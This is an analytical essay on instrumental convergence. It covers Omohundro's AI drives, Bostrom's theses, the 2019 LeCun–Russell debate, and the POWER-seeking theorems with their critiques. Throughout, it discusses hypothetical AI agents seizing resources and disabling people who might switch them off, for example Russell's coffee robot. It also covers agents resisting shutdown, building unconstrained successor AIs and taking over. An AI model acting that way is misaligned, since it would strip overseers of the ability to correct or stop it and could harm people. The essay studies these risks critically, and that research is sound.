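# Whether goal-directed AI agents would seek resources and compete for them

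## What the claim says and where it came from

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will share many intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources. If almost every capable AI system has reason to gather energy, money and computing power, these systems may come into conflict with people and with one another over those resources, and many writers on AI risk argue that they will.

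The usual illustration is a robot that plays chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave this imaginary robot one objective, to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to pay for chess books and tutors, so it seeks more of both, although nobody programmed it to. Omohundro concluded that a robot with no other values would break into computers and rob banks.

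The robot's final goal is winning at chess. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Money is an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps with another goal. If books, tutors and processors all became free, the robot would stop wanting money but would still want to win at chess. In the sense that matters for the argument, a machine wants something if it selects actions because it expects them to bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything.

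### The basic terms

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve an objective. The chess robot is one, unlike a printed table of chess openings. The definition does not specify how the system works inside. In a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) said he did not care whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, since the same pressures would act on all of them.

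Such an agent needs a way to compare plans with uncertain outcomes. The standard one is expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot has time for 100 games and wins half of them on its present computer. It could instead give up ten games to bargain for a faster processor, with an 80 per cent chance of getting it. It would win 70 per cent of the remaining 90 games with the new processor (63 wins) and half of them without it (45 wins). Playing on gives 50 expected wins. Bargaining gives 0.8 × 63 + 0.2 × 45 = 59.4, so the robot bargains, even though its objective counts only wins and gives the processor no value of its own.

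Much of the formal work on the subject uses Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between states, each with a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A small model of the robot has three states. On the slow computer, the robot wins an average of 0.5 games per step. In the workshop, where it installs the new processor, it wins none. On the fast computer, it wins an average of 0.7. From the slow computer, it can stay there or enter the workshop, which leads to the fast computer one step later.

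The better choice depends on the discount factor, a number γ from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. At γ = 0.9, a win one step away counts as 0.9 of a win and a win two steps away as 0.81. Over an endless run of steps, staying with the slow computer is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), while going through the workshop is worth 0.7γ/(1 − γ). The robot upgrades only if γ exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71.

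A resource is anything an agent can use up or occupy in pursuing a goal, such as energy, matter, money, computing power or space. A resource is rival if one agent's use of it prevents another from using it. If two chess robots share a computing cluster that runs one program at a time, each hour on it is rival because only one robot can use it. A network connection with plenty of spare capacity is not rival, since both robots can send their moves over it without slowing each other down.

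Agents compete when one does better by leaving another with less, whether or not either intends harm. Two robots that bid for the same hour on a computing cluster are competing even if each sees only a price and has no model of the other. Hostility is action aimed at harming, disabling or excluding another agent. One robot would be hostile if it corrupted the other's software to stop it from bidding.

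### Omohundro's drives

In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro listed natural drives of self-improving systems, including self-preservation. The better-known statement of the claim is *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted in November 2007 and published in a conference volume in February 2008. In it he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will have a number of drives, including one to acquire resources. By a drive he meant a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he presented the claim as a reason to design systems carefully.

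In the 2008 talk, Omohundro listed the resources as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do work. He reasoned that having more of these helps a system do better at almost any goal. He added that a system pursuing such a goal has no initial concern for anyone it hurts in getting them.

Omohundro supported the words "of any design" with a further argument, taken from economics. An agent whose choices do not fit expected utility maximisation can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. His example was a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, spending time and energy, and never ends up better off by his own standards. A system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. Omohundro therefore expected systems that start from very different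 designs to end up acting like the rational agents of economic theory, with the drives that follow from that.

Omohundro later stated the resource claim as a conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help one to play better chess, then one should try to get more resources. In *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014), he reported that the article containing the chess robot, published in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2014, had become the journal's most downloaded paper.

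### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it the wording that later writers most often discuss. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with the underlying thought but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge that people may or may not resist through willpower. He observed that most people have no drive to fill out a tax return, yet filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal because it averts trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want.

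Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that achieving any of several instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. The five candidates he discussed are acquiring resources, self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, improving one's own thinking, and better technology.

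He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". In principle, an agent of almost any degree of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An extremely intelligent system could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed some weak constraints. For example, a mind too simple to store complicated motives cannot have them, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he said explicitly that it does not imply any particular combination is easy to build.

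If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine's great intelligence is no reason to expect it to be benevolent, or modest in what it takes. Someone could still predict a good deal about its conduct by knowing what its designers successfully built in, or that it is a copy of a human mind. The convergence thesis is meant to let even an observer who knows almost nothing about the machine's final goal make some predictions. Such an observer can predict that the machine will pursue the instrumental values, but not which particular actions it will choose. Bostrom thought this kind of prediction would become more useful as agents grew more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it.

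Bostrom argued that an agent with mature technology would have reason to keep acquiring resources, even if it had no social rivals and so no use for wealth as a mark of status. Matter and energy can serve almost any goal, for example as extra computers, backup systems or defences. Getting more would also become much easier once the agent could build self-replicating spacecraft, since a single successful probe could begin the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about what happened on its home planet could use distant resources to calculate better plans for that planet and to protect it.

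Bostrom's strongest claims are about what he called a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't expand easily or that compete with others of similar power, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. When an agent is unsure whether powerful rivals exist, Bostrom wrote, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend". He still saw a danger to people in the thesis. A machine devoted to calculating digits of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to remove threats to itself, and human beings are made of physical resources and might be among the threats. More recently, *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,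 restates the argument and includes preventing the rise of competing AIs among the strategic priorities it describes.

### From usefulness to hostility

The path from a harmless objective to a fight over resources has four steps:

1. Resources are useful for most final goals.
2. Agents will therefore seek them.
3. Seeking them sets agents against one another.
4. That opposition becomes hostile.

In his account of the chess robot, Omohundro moves in a few lines from the usefulness of resources to taking them from others. He argues that more resources usually allow better outcomes, so systems will try to acquire them. They will try to do so quickly, partly because whoever arrives first can keep others out. Where others already hold resources, systems will have reason to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade and murder are very different, and wanting a resource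 does not determine which an agent would choose. Each of the four steps can fail even if the earlier ones hold.

Resources are not useful for every goal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. A stockpile would not help such an AI.

An agent may not seek resources even when they are useful to it. The drawbacks of getting them may outweigh the benefits, as in the Markov decision process above when γ is low, or the agent may have other goals that conflict with seeking them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, divides Bostrom's thesis into "Goal Realization", the claim that certain things would help with many goals, and "Goal Pursuit", the claim that many agents would pursue those things. He objects that the first claim does not establish the second.

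Agents that seek resources do not necessarily compete for them. Two robots that both want electricity are not competing if each has its own solar panel and neither panel shades the other. Agents compete only when one agent's use of a resource leaves less for others and there is too little for everyone who wants it, or at least when one agent gains something from another having less.

Competition can stay peaceful. Firms that want the same building usually just bid against each other. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considered an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. He argued that its choice would depend on whether cooperating or attacking had the higher expected utility. A lower chance of victory therefore weakens the motive to attack.

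### The exchange of 2019

Most of the later disagreements already appear in a public argument among well-known researchers. On 26 September 2019 *Scientific American* published *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two evolved together in primates, whereas AI systems did not go through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, a commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that power and survival are instrumental goals for almost any ultimate goal, and that LeCun had never addressed this point. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, joined the discussion. Ben Pace preserved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence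 between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

Russell held that even a robot built only to fetch coffee can have reason to disable a person who might switch it off. LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that they could correct the objective when problems appeared. He also doubted that instrumental goals are strong motives at all, and pointed to orangutans as evidence. Zador objected that attacking people would rarely be the robot's best plan, because they would retaliate. Russell replied that designers give machines the wrong objective all the time, citing Facebook's past practice of maximising clicks. Bengio, who tried to summarise the two sides during the debate, thought they mainly disagreed about whether people can handle a mismatch between a machine's objective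 and human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, and that Russell was not.

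## Whether useful resources will be sought

Few people dispute that a chess robot with more computing power would win more games. They disagree about whether it would go and get that power, and about how much it would take before it stopped. The argument that it would take a great deal needs five premises:

1. The system is a goal-directed agent.
2. Nobody can count on those goals being modest or friendly to people.
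3. For almost any goal, some plan that uses more resources does better than a plan that uses fewer.
4. No plan that avoids gathering resources does better still.
5. Gathering them costs the agent less, by its own standards, than they are worth to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a recent version of this argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person, to end up caring about many strange things that its makers can neither predict nor shape. Its instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to other goals, should be easier to predict, just as almost all drivers have to stop for fuel wherever they are going. They argue that the AI need not dislike anyone to want more resources. If it has even a few wants that nothing fully satisfies, it does better with the whole universe's resources than with a share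 of them. They limit this claim to "almost" any goal because a superintelligence that cared deeply about people is possible.

The fuel analogy makes it plausible that agents with different goals will all want some resources, but it doesn't support the further conclusion that they will want all of them. Drivers fill the tank and leave. They don't buy the petrol station, which would only delay their trip.

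Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, states the third premise more exactly. An agent will use every joule it can get if, for every plan open to it, another plan uses one more joule and has higher expected utility. Agents that make paperclips or diamonds meet this condition. So does an agent that only wants a button to stay pressed, if it can use the mass and energy of another star to raise the probability of that from 0.999 to 0.9999.

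The same entry shows why the argument needs the fourth premise. A traveller could reach San Francisco with a $20,000 plane ticket, but a $400 ticket also gets them there and leaves money for other things. Buying the expensive ticket is a mistake, even though it is more useful than staying at home. Arbital answers that "acquire resources" is a very broad category, so the best plan for most goals probably falls inside it. A narrow method, such as mining with pickaxes, is much more likely to be worse than some alternative.

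### Worth having and worth pursuing

Informal versions of the argument tend to leave out the fifth premise. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) distinguishes what would be valuable for an agent to have from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow, a philosopher, with many of his ends, but he is not at all likely to try for it, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take, and he might well fail. He also imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Sia doesn't need to hoard resources or develop advanced technology first, and doing so would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

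Gallow thinks the phrase "will be incentivised" is ambiguous. It can mean that an agent would benefit from having more power, or that trying to get more power is its best option. The first claim is easy to show, but predicting the agent's behaviour requires the second. Some definitions of power make the first claim trivially true. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then any agent is better off with it, but in the same sense any agent is better off with birthday candles that require no sacrifice.

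One reply is that these examples involve ordinary obstacles, such as time and risk, which shrink as capability rises. Becoming a billionaire is slow and risky for a philosopher but might be quick and safe for a superintelligence. Bostrom, for example, imagined self-replicating spacecraft that would keep making resources easier to obtain, so he thought that expansion might continue even if each addition helped much less than the one before. He also did not think that impatience would end the expansion, because an agent that discounts the future cares equally little about the resources that a spacecraft launched in 100 million years will use and those it will bring back.

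Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want. Anyone who says that the costs will be low for Sia is therefore assuming something about Sia's desires, and those who accept the orthogonality thesis should be wary of doing that. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi may prefer not to interrupt its calculations to collect more matter.

This seems right about some drawbacks but not others. Delay and the risk of failure are bad for almost any agent with a goal in the future, and a more capable agent can usually reduce both. But an aversion to harming people, or to interrupting a calculation, does not shrink as the agent's skill grows. Greater skill can also make the resource less useful, since if Sia is clever enough to get rich in an afternoon, it can probably fetch the milk without the money.

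### How much is enough

When an agent stops acquiring resources depends on both what it gains and what it loses by getting more, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a system can send any number of robots to fetch one cup of coffee. Each robot has an independent 50% chance of getting through, so the probability that at least one of r robots succeeds is 1 − 0.5^r. The system scores 1 if the coffee arrives and loses 0.01 for each robot it sends.

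The first robot adds 0.5 to the probability of success and the second adds 0.25. The sixth adds about 0.016, which is more than it costs, but the seventh adds about 0.008, which is less. The system therefore sends six robots, accepts a failure rate of about 1.6 per cent, and has no use for the rest of the fleet.

The system can complete a bounded objective, such as the coffee order, but it can always make more progress on an open-ended one. Suppose the system instead runs a delivery business in which every robot brings in 0.02 and costs 0.01. The thousandth robot is worth as much as the first, so the system keeps acquiring robots as long as they are available at that price.

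The table shows what happens as robots get cheaper. Its middle column covers a bounded task in which extra robots reduce the probability of failure more slowly, to 1/(1 + r).

| Cost of each robot | Coffee, each robot halves the chance of failure | Coffee, chance of failure is 1/(1 + r) | Business, each robot brings in 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 robots | 9 robots | no limit |
| 0.001 | 9 robots | 31 robots | no limit |
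| 0.000001 | 19 robots | 999 robots | no limit |

A bounded task uses more resources as their cost falls, and how much more depends on how quickly the benefit of adding them shrinks. When each robot halves the remaining doubt, a ten-thousandfold cut in price only about triples the number of robots. If robots cost nothing, none of the three systems ever has a reason to stop adding them.

### After the coffee arrives

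In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun said that a robot's instinct for self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee, and that people can then turn it off. This is correct if the robot's score can't change after it delivers the coffee.

The usual reply is that an agent can gain from further effort even after finishing a task, because it is never completely sure that it has finished. Bostrom imagined an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check would help less than the last, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had higher expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another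 page of their supplement, about an AI that wants only to paint one car red. It could spend more energy making sure that the car was red, and build defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

The defences serve the goal of keeping the car red forever, which is different from the goal of painting it. Painting the car is a task that ends, but an agent that must keep it red has work to do for as long as the car exists. The repeated checking is a better reply to LeCun, but it depends on the checks using almost no resources, a condition that Bostrom included. In the coffee example, the seventh robot is in effect one more precaution, and the system chooses not to use it.

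It declines because of the 0.01, which has to reflect something the agent values. A person who has made 32 paperclips has other uses for their time, but an agent whose only goal is to make them has no other use for its time and energy once they exist, so one more check takes nothing away from anything it values. LeCun's robot will reliably stop only if its designers end the task at a definite point, penalize it for using resources, or give it something else to value.

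LeCun's remark also leaves out the time before delivery, when the coffee robot that Russell described has reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. Russell gave the robot a button that does this. Because pressing it carries no penalty, the robot's best plan includes pressing it however small the chance of a switch-off. If pressing carried a penalty of 0.01, against a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and the robot were otherwise sure to succeed, it would press only when the chance of a switch-off was above 1 per cent.

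The safeguard terms that LeCun wanted in a machine's objective would act as penalties, and they work much better when the objective is bounded. If a robot can gain at most 1 from fetching coffee, a penalty of 2 for disabling someone outweighs anything it could gain by doing so. With an open-ended objective, the possible gains could be large enough to outweigh any fixed penalty. So LeCun had good reason to single out open-ended objectives as foolish.

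The penalty still has to cover the right actions. Arbital warns that when programmers rule out one unwanted plan, the agent may switch to the most similar plan that they did not rule out. For example, an AI whose objective includes having an off-switch might build other AIs that have none.

### Moderate and extreme amounts

Even if an agent has some reason to acquire more resources, the reason may be too weak to matter. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, starts from the idea that an action promotes a goal by making the goal more likely. He argues that this must mean more likely than under some other action. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but that is alarming only if agents often have to choose between those two options.

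Sharadin draws a parallel with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. This is no reason to avoid Brett, since he will rarely face that choice. Sharadin says people could similarly make it rare for agents to face a choice between everything and nothing, by guaranteeing every agent, artificial or human, a basic income.

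The comparison relevant to danger is between extreme and moderate amounts of resources, and Sharadin thinks that for many goals an extreme amount is no more useful than a moderate one. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million, and someone who wants to be middle-class would do worse by acquiring a fortune.

Bostrom's paperclip checker weakens the gum example somewhat. With $1 million, the buyer could send a second person to another shop in case the first had sold out, so the probabilities may not be exactly equal. But Sharadin also claims that any reasons to acquire extreme amounts are probably very weak, and that claim still stands. In the coffee example, the seventieth robot makes success more likely, but by so little that the system would send it only if it had to give up almost nothing to do so.

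Neither point applies to an open-ended objective, for which extreme amounts of resources are far better than moderate ones. Sharadin replies that nobody has given a reason to expect a large share of a superintelligence's goals to be open-ended, and that drawing goals at random does not produce such a share. The next section covers several theorems about what randomly drawn goals imply.

### Agents with several goals

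The agents discussed so far have mostly had one goal each. People have many, and Thorstad thinks this is a large part of why they do not grab whatever would be useful to them. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would pursue those things. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds a third, much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many agents would be likely to pursue those things to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded.

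Thorstad hopes to be paid every month because money helps with many of his goals. But he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even fewer people seek total control over humanity, partly because most people expect they would fail and partly because they find the prospect unappealing. An argument for the third claim therefore has to show that AI systems would lack such scruples or override them.

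Yudkowsky and Soares draw nearly the opposite conclusion about agents with several goals. They argue that if even one goal has no limit, the goals taken together have none. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen do not stockpile it. Their desire for wealth, or for a better world, is harder to satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI with a great many complicated goals is likely to have at least one without a limit, which is enough for it to prefer having the rest of the universe's resources.

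The coffee system can show how both lessons might be true. Suppose it has a second, minor goal under which every robot adds 0.002 in value, however many it already has. If acquiring each robot subtracts 0.01, the system still stops at six. If acquiring each one subtracts only 0.001, every further robot brings a net gain and the system never stops. A minor open-ended goal that has no effect when resources are hard to acquire can therefore determine the system's behavior when they become easy to acquire.

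Suppose that each robot also takes something from a person, and that the system counts this as a loss of 0.005. The system stops again, this time after seven robots. Better technology can push the price of a robot towards zero without reducing this loss, which comes from what the system values.

The system's concern for others has to grow with the amount it takes. If it counted the harm only once, as a loss of 5, a net gain of 0.001 per robot would outweigh that loss after 5,000 robots. Thorstad calls this kind of failure "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so much that the amount it could feasibly achieve outweighs the harm of disempowering people. He contrasts it with mild misalignment, in which an AI's goals differ a little from what people would want. For example, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

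The main question is therefore whether AI systems will have strong enough scruples, which is partly an empirical matter. In one example Thorstad discusses, which directly concerns resources, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting keys as well as opening chests. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Because it valued keys for their own sake, it had no reason to stop collecting them when the chests ran out. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems and that no known case approaches the degree of failure his third claim needs. He expects these errors to become rarer as systems train on broader data, and he cites language models' grasp of morality in support.

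Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the convergence thesis. He argues that if agents tend by default to seek power, it is at least hard to be very confident, before deploying a new one, that training has removed the tendency. The argument works without showing that agents will lack scruples, but it assumes that aligning AI systems is hard, and Tarsney thinks it is unclear whether that will prove true.

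### Agents that settle for good enough

Designers might instead try to build a satisficer, an agent that stops when it has done well enough. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) gives the example of a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips. It meets that target once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that tries to maximise a bounded objective would keep recounting its paperclips.

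Armstrong worries that satisficers would want to become maximisers. A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its target, and if it can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser is one such plan. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a very lazy person who sees a chance to create a much harder-working servant. "Want" seems too strong for the basic case, because the satisficer's rule does not favour this plan over others that reach the target, though it does not exclude it either. What the agent does depends on how it picks among plans that are good enough, which the target alone does not determine.

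Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that training an AI to be lazy would make it only superficially lazy, at least if it were able to do something like cure cancer. They think steadily pursuing a goal is a simpler and more stable way for a mind to plan than making some effort, but not too much, and never building anything that tries harder. They base this on their reading of past research and report no experiment that tests it, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Their commercial argument, in *Can we just make it lazy?*, is easier to assess. They say users do not want an AI that is lazy about their requests, so a company that sold one would be at a disadvantage.

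Designers could also limit what an agent takes without making it lazy. Arbital makes an exception to its thesis for agents whose objectives penalise large effects on the world and whose goals can all be satisfied within a limited region of space and time with limited effort. An agent that met both conditions would probably acquire the minimum it needed. Its designers would have to build it that way deliberately, and if they failed, it would have the usual incentives to acquire more.

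A limit on what an AI wants also has to be low enough to help. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI might be fully satisfied with one galaxy, which would not protect the people living in it. Other limits are very low. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers consider granting some unintended wants, because refusing them needlessly makes a cooperative situation adversarial. For example, if an AI wanted a grader to give its behaviour a high score, developers could easily arrange that without changing the deployed model. Redwood Research does not expect this to keep working indefinitely as AI systems become vastly more powerful than humanity.

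## What the theorems show about options and resources

To prove that most goals favour gathering resources, we first have to define "most", since there are infinitely many possible goals. Researchers have done this in two ways. One is to draw goals at random, giving each outcome a reward from some probability distribution, and work out how often a given action is best. The other is to start with any goal, shuffle its rewards among the outcomes in every possible way (each shuffle is called a permutation), and count how many of the resulting goals favour each action.

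Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the counting with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he survives and finishes with either a cherry or an apple. If a goal gives death 10 points, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, turning left is best. There are six ways to assign these scores to the three outcomes. Two give the 10 to death, and the other four give it to a fruit, which makes turning right best. The count is the same for any three different scores.

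In a slightly larger case, an agent stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to one room and the right corridor leads to three, and the agent stays for good in whichever room it enters. The corridors give no reward. Each room gives a fixed reward at every step, and the four rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. The best room is equally likely to be any of the four, and three of them are on the right, so going right is best three times in four. Equivalently, 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the rooms put the highest on the right. Going right is usually best because more of the rooms are there, so an agent can prefer it without valuing freedom for its own sake.

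### Measuring POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a general theory on this idea. They treat power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it in a Markov decision process with a quantity they write in capitals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state and γ is the discount factor. R is one possible goal, which assigns a reward to every state, so R(s) is the reward for being in s. V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent with this goal would collect from s onwards if it acted optimally. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. E averages over goals drawn from a distribution that the user of the formula chooses.

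The fraction at the front rescales the result. Total reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and multiplying by 1 − γ turns it into something like an average per step. Dividing by γ corrects for the remaining rewards starting one step late.

At the start of the right corridor, the agent can choose the best of three rooms. If that room pays m per step, the agent will collect γm + γ²m + γ³m and so on, which adds up to γm/(1 − γ). The fraction cancels everything except m. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three draws averages 0.75, so the right corridor has a POWER of 0.75. The left corridor has only one room, whose reward averages 0.5, and so its POWER is 0.5. (It is a coincidence that 0.75 is also the chance that going right is best. One number is an average reward and the other is a probability.)

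An action is more POWER-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The result of this comparison depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in the distribution rewarded only the left-hand room, the left corridor would have more POWER than the right. Turner and colleagues therefore also shuffle the distributions and check which corridor has more POWER in most of the shuffles.

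### The two theorems

To define "more options" exactly, Turner and colleagues describe each option by the discounted time the agent would spend in each state if it followed a particular plan. F(s) is the set of all such options from state s. It contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option at s′ into an option at s. In the fork, swapping the left corridor and its room with the right corridor and any one of its rooms does this, so the right corridor offers a copy of every option the left one has, plus others.

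In slightly simplified form, the first theorem says that states with more options tend to have more POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then for every discount factor:

POWER(s, γ) ≥<sub>most</sub> POWER(s′, γ)

The second theorem says that keeping options open tends to be the best move. Suppose that the options after action a contain a copy of those after action a′, and that the agent can reach the states beyond them only by taking one of these two actions now. Then:

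P(s, a, γ) ≥<sub>most</sub> P(s, a′, γ)

P(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is an optimal action in s, for a goal drawn from the distribution.

The symbol ≥<sub>most</sub> means that, for any distribution of goals, at least as many of its permutations make the left side larger as make the right side larger. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the side with more options cannot lose. That side can tie, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech.

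Turner and Tadepalli later quantified this majority. If every goal that favours A can be turned into n different goals that favour B, then at least n times as many permutations favour B as favour A. In the fork, a goal that favours the left-hand room can be turned into one that favours the right by swapping that room's reward with the reward of any of the three rooms on the right. So n is 3, and three quarters of the permutations again favour the right.

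Another theorem drops the assumption that the agent is a perfect optimiser. It requires only that the agent's decision rule be "retargetable", which means roughly that changing a setting of the rule can redirect its choice from A to B. For example, suppose a rule takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. This rule optimises nothing, yet it avoids the ghost under five of its six settings. The theorem does not apply to a rule that goes to the ghost under every setting, because that rule is not retargetable.

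The wider theorem is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the theorems because real systems are never optimal, but it also covers choices that have little to do with power. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, Turner and Tadepalli compare moving down with the four other opening moves. For an agent that takes the move with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other moves as favour moving down, only because there are four of them.

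### From options to resources

These results apply most clearly to shutdown. A Markov decision process usually represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, while an agent that keeps running can end up in many different states. For agents that care only about their long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues prove that most permutations of any goal favour ending up somewhere other than a given state of this kind. In Pac-Man, for example, dying immediately leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach.

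They do not prove such a theorem about resources, but they conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. A proof would have to account for the time it takes to collect resources, as a change to the fork shows. Suppose the agent can walk straight into room A, or spend one step collecting money that lets it enter A, B or C. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, collecting the money is best with probability 2γ/3, which is 60 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 50 per cent at γ = 0.75. The second theorem does not cover this choice, because the extra step prevents any relabelling from turning the direct route into one of the routes with money.

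If the money opens k extra rooms, the probability becomes γk/(k + 1). A resource is therefore worth fetching for more goals when it opens more rooms, and is never worth the step when it opens none.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. One move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first move is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals. It gives access to an additional outcome, which raises the average because it is sometimes much better, but that outcome doesn't help with most goals.

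Their paper states that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner (2022) went further in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world. The theorems alone don't support that prediction, which also requires the conjecture about resources, or something like it, and a world in which the agent could take over and would gain more than it lost by doing so.

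Thorstad also argues that a tendency to keep options open does not show how much an agent would take from others to do so. An agent with a lot of POWER is well placed to achieve whatever goals it has, and these might include helping humanity or saving the whales.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also objects that the results depend on how many states the model contains. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state might stand for an internal process, such as counting sheep.

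If the room on the left of the fork is shutdown, going right is best for three quarters of random goals. If nine Dreamland rooms replace the shutdown room, nine of the twelve rooms are on the left, so going left is best for three quarters of random goals. The prediction reverses, although an outside observer would see little difference, because in both cases a machine that goes left stops doing anything in the world.

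Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then telling agents about Dreamland would be an easy solution to the danger. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the Dreamland states are and value them all about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but he says accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If a thousand similar states matter no more than one, the fact that a model represents shutdown by a single state proves little.

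The second reply seems better than Thorstad allows. It gives up counting states, but defenders can instead count the differences that goals are likely to be about, and the outside world has many more of these than a sealed-off machine. An agent that keeps running could also count sheep on its own hardware if it wanted to, so staying outside offers roughly what Dreamland offers and much else. But defenders then have to say which differences real goals are about, and that cannot be derived from the theorems.

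Even if the first reply is right, it would not easily remove the danger. An agent that prefers Dreamland to everything else would go there before doing any work. Developers want an agent that works until they ask it to stop and then stops willingly, and adding harmless states does not produce that behavior.

### Goals that training leaves open

Thorstad's other main objection is that we learn little about an agent by permuting its goal. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of permutations that rank a crime highest from a half to three quarters, but it does not make Thorstad much more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of an AI system that can learn values and has been trained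 reasonably well.

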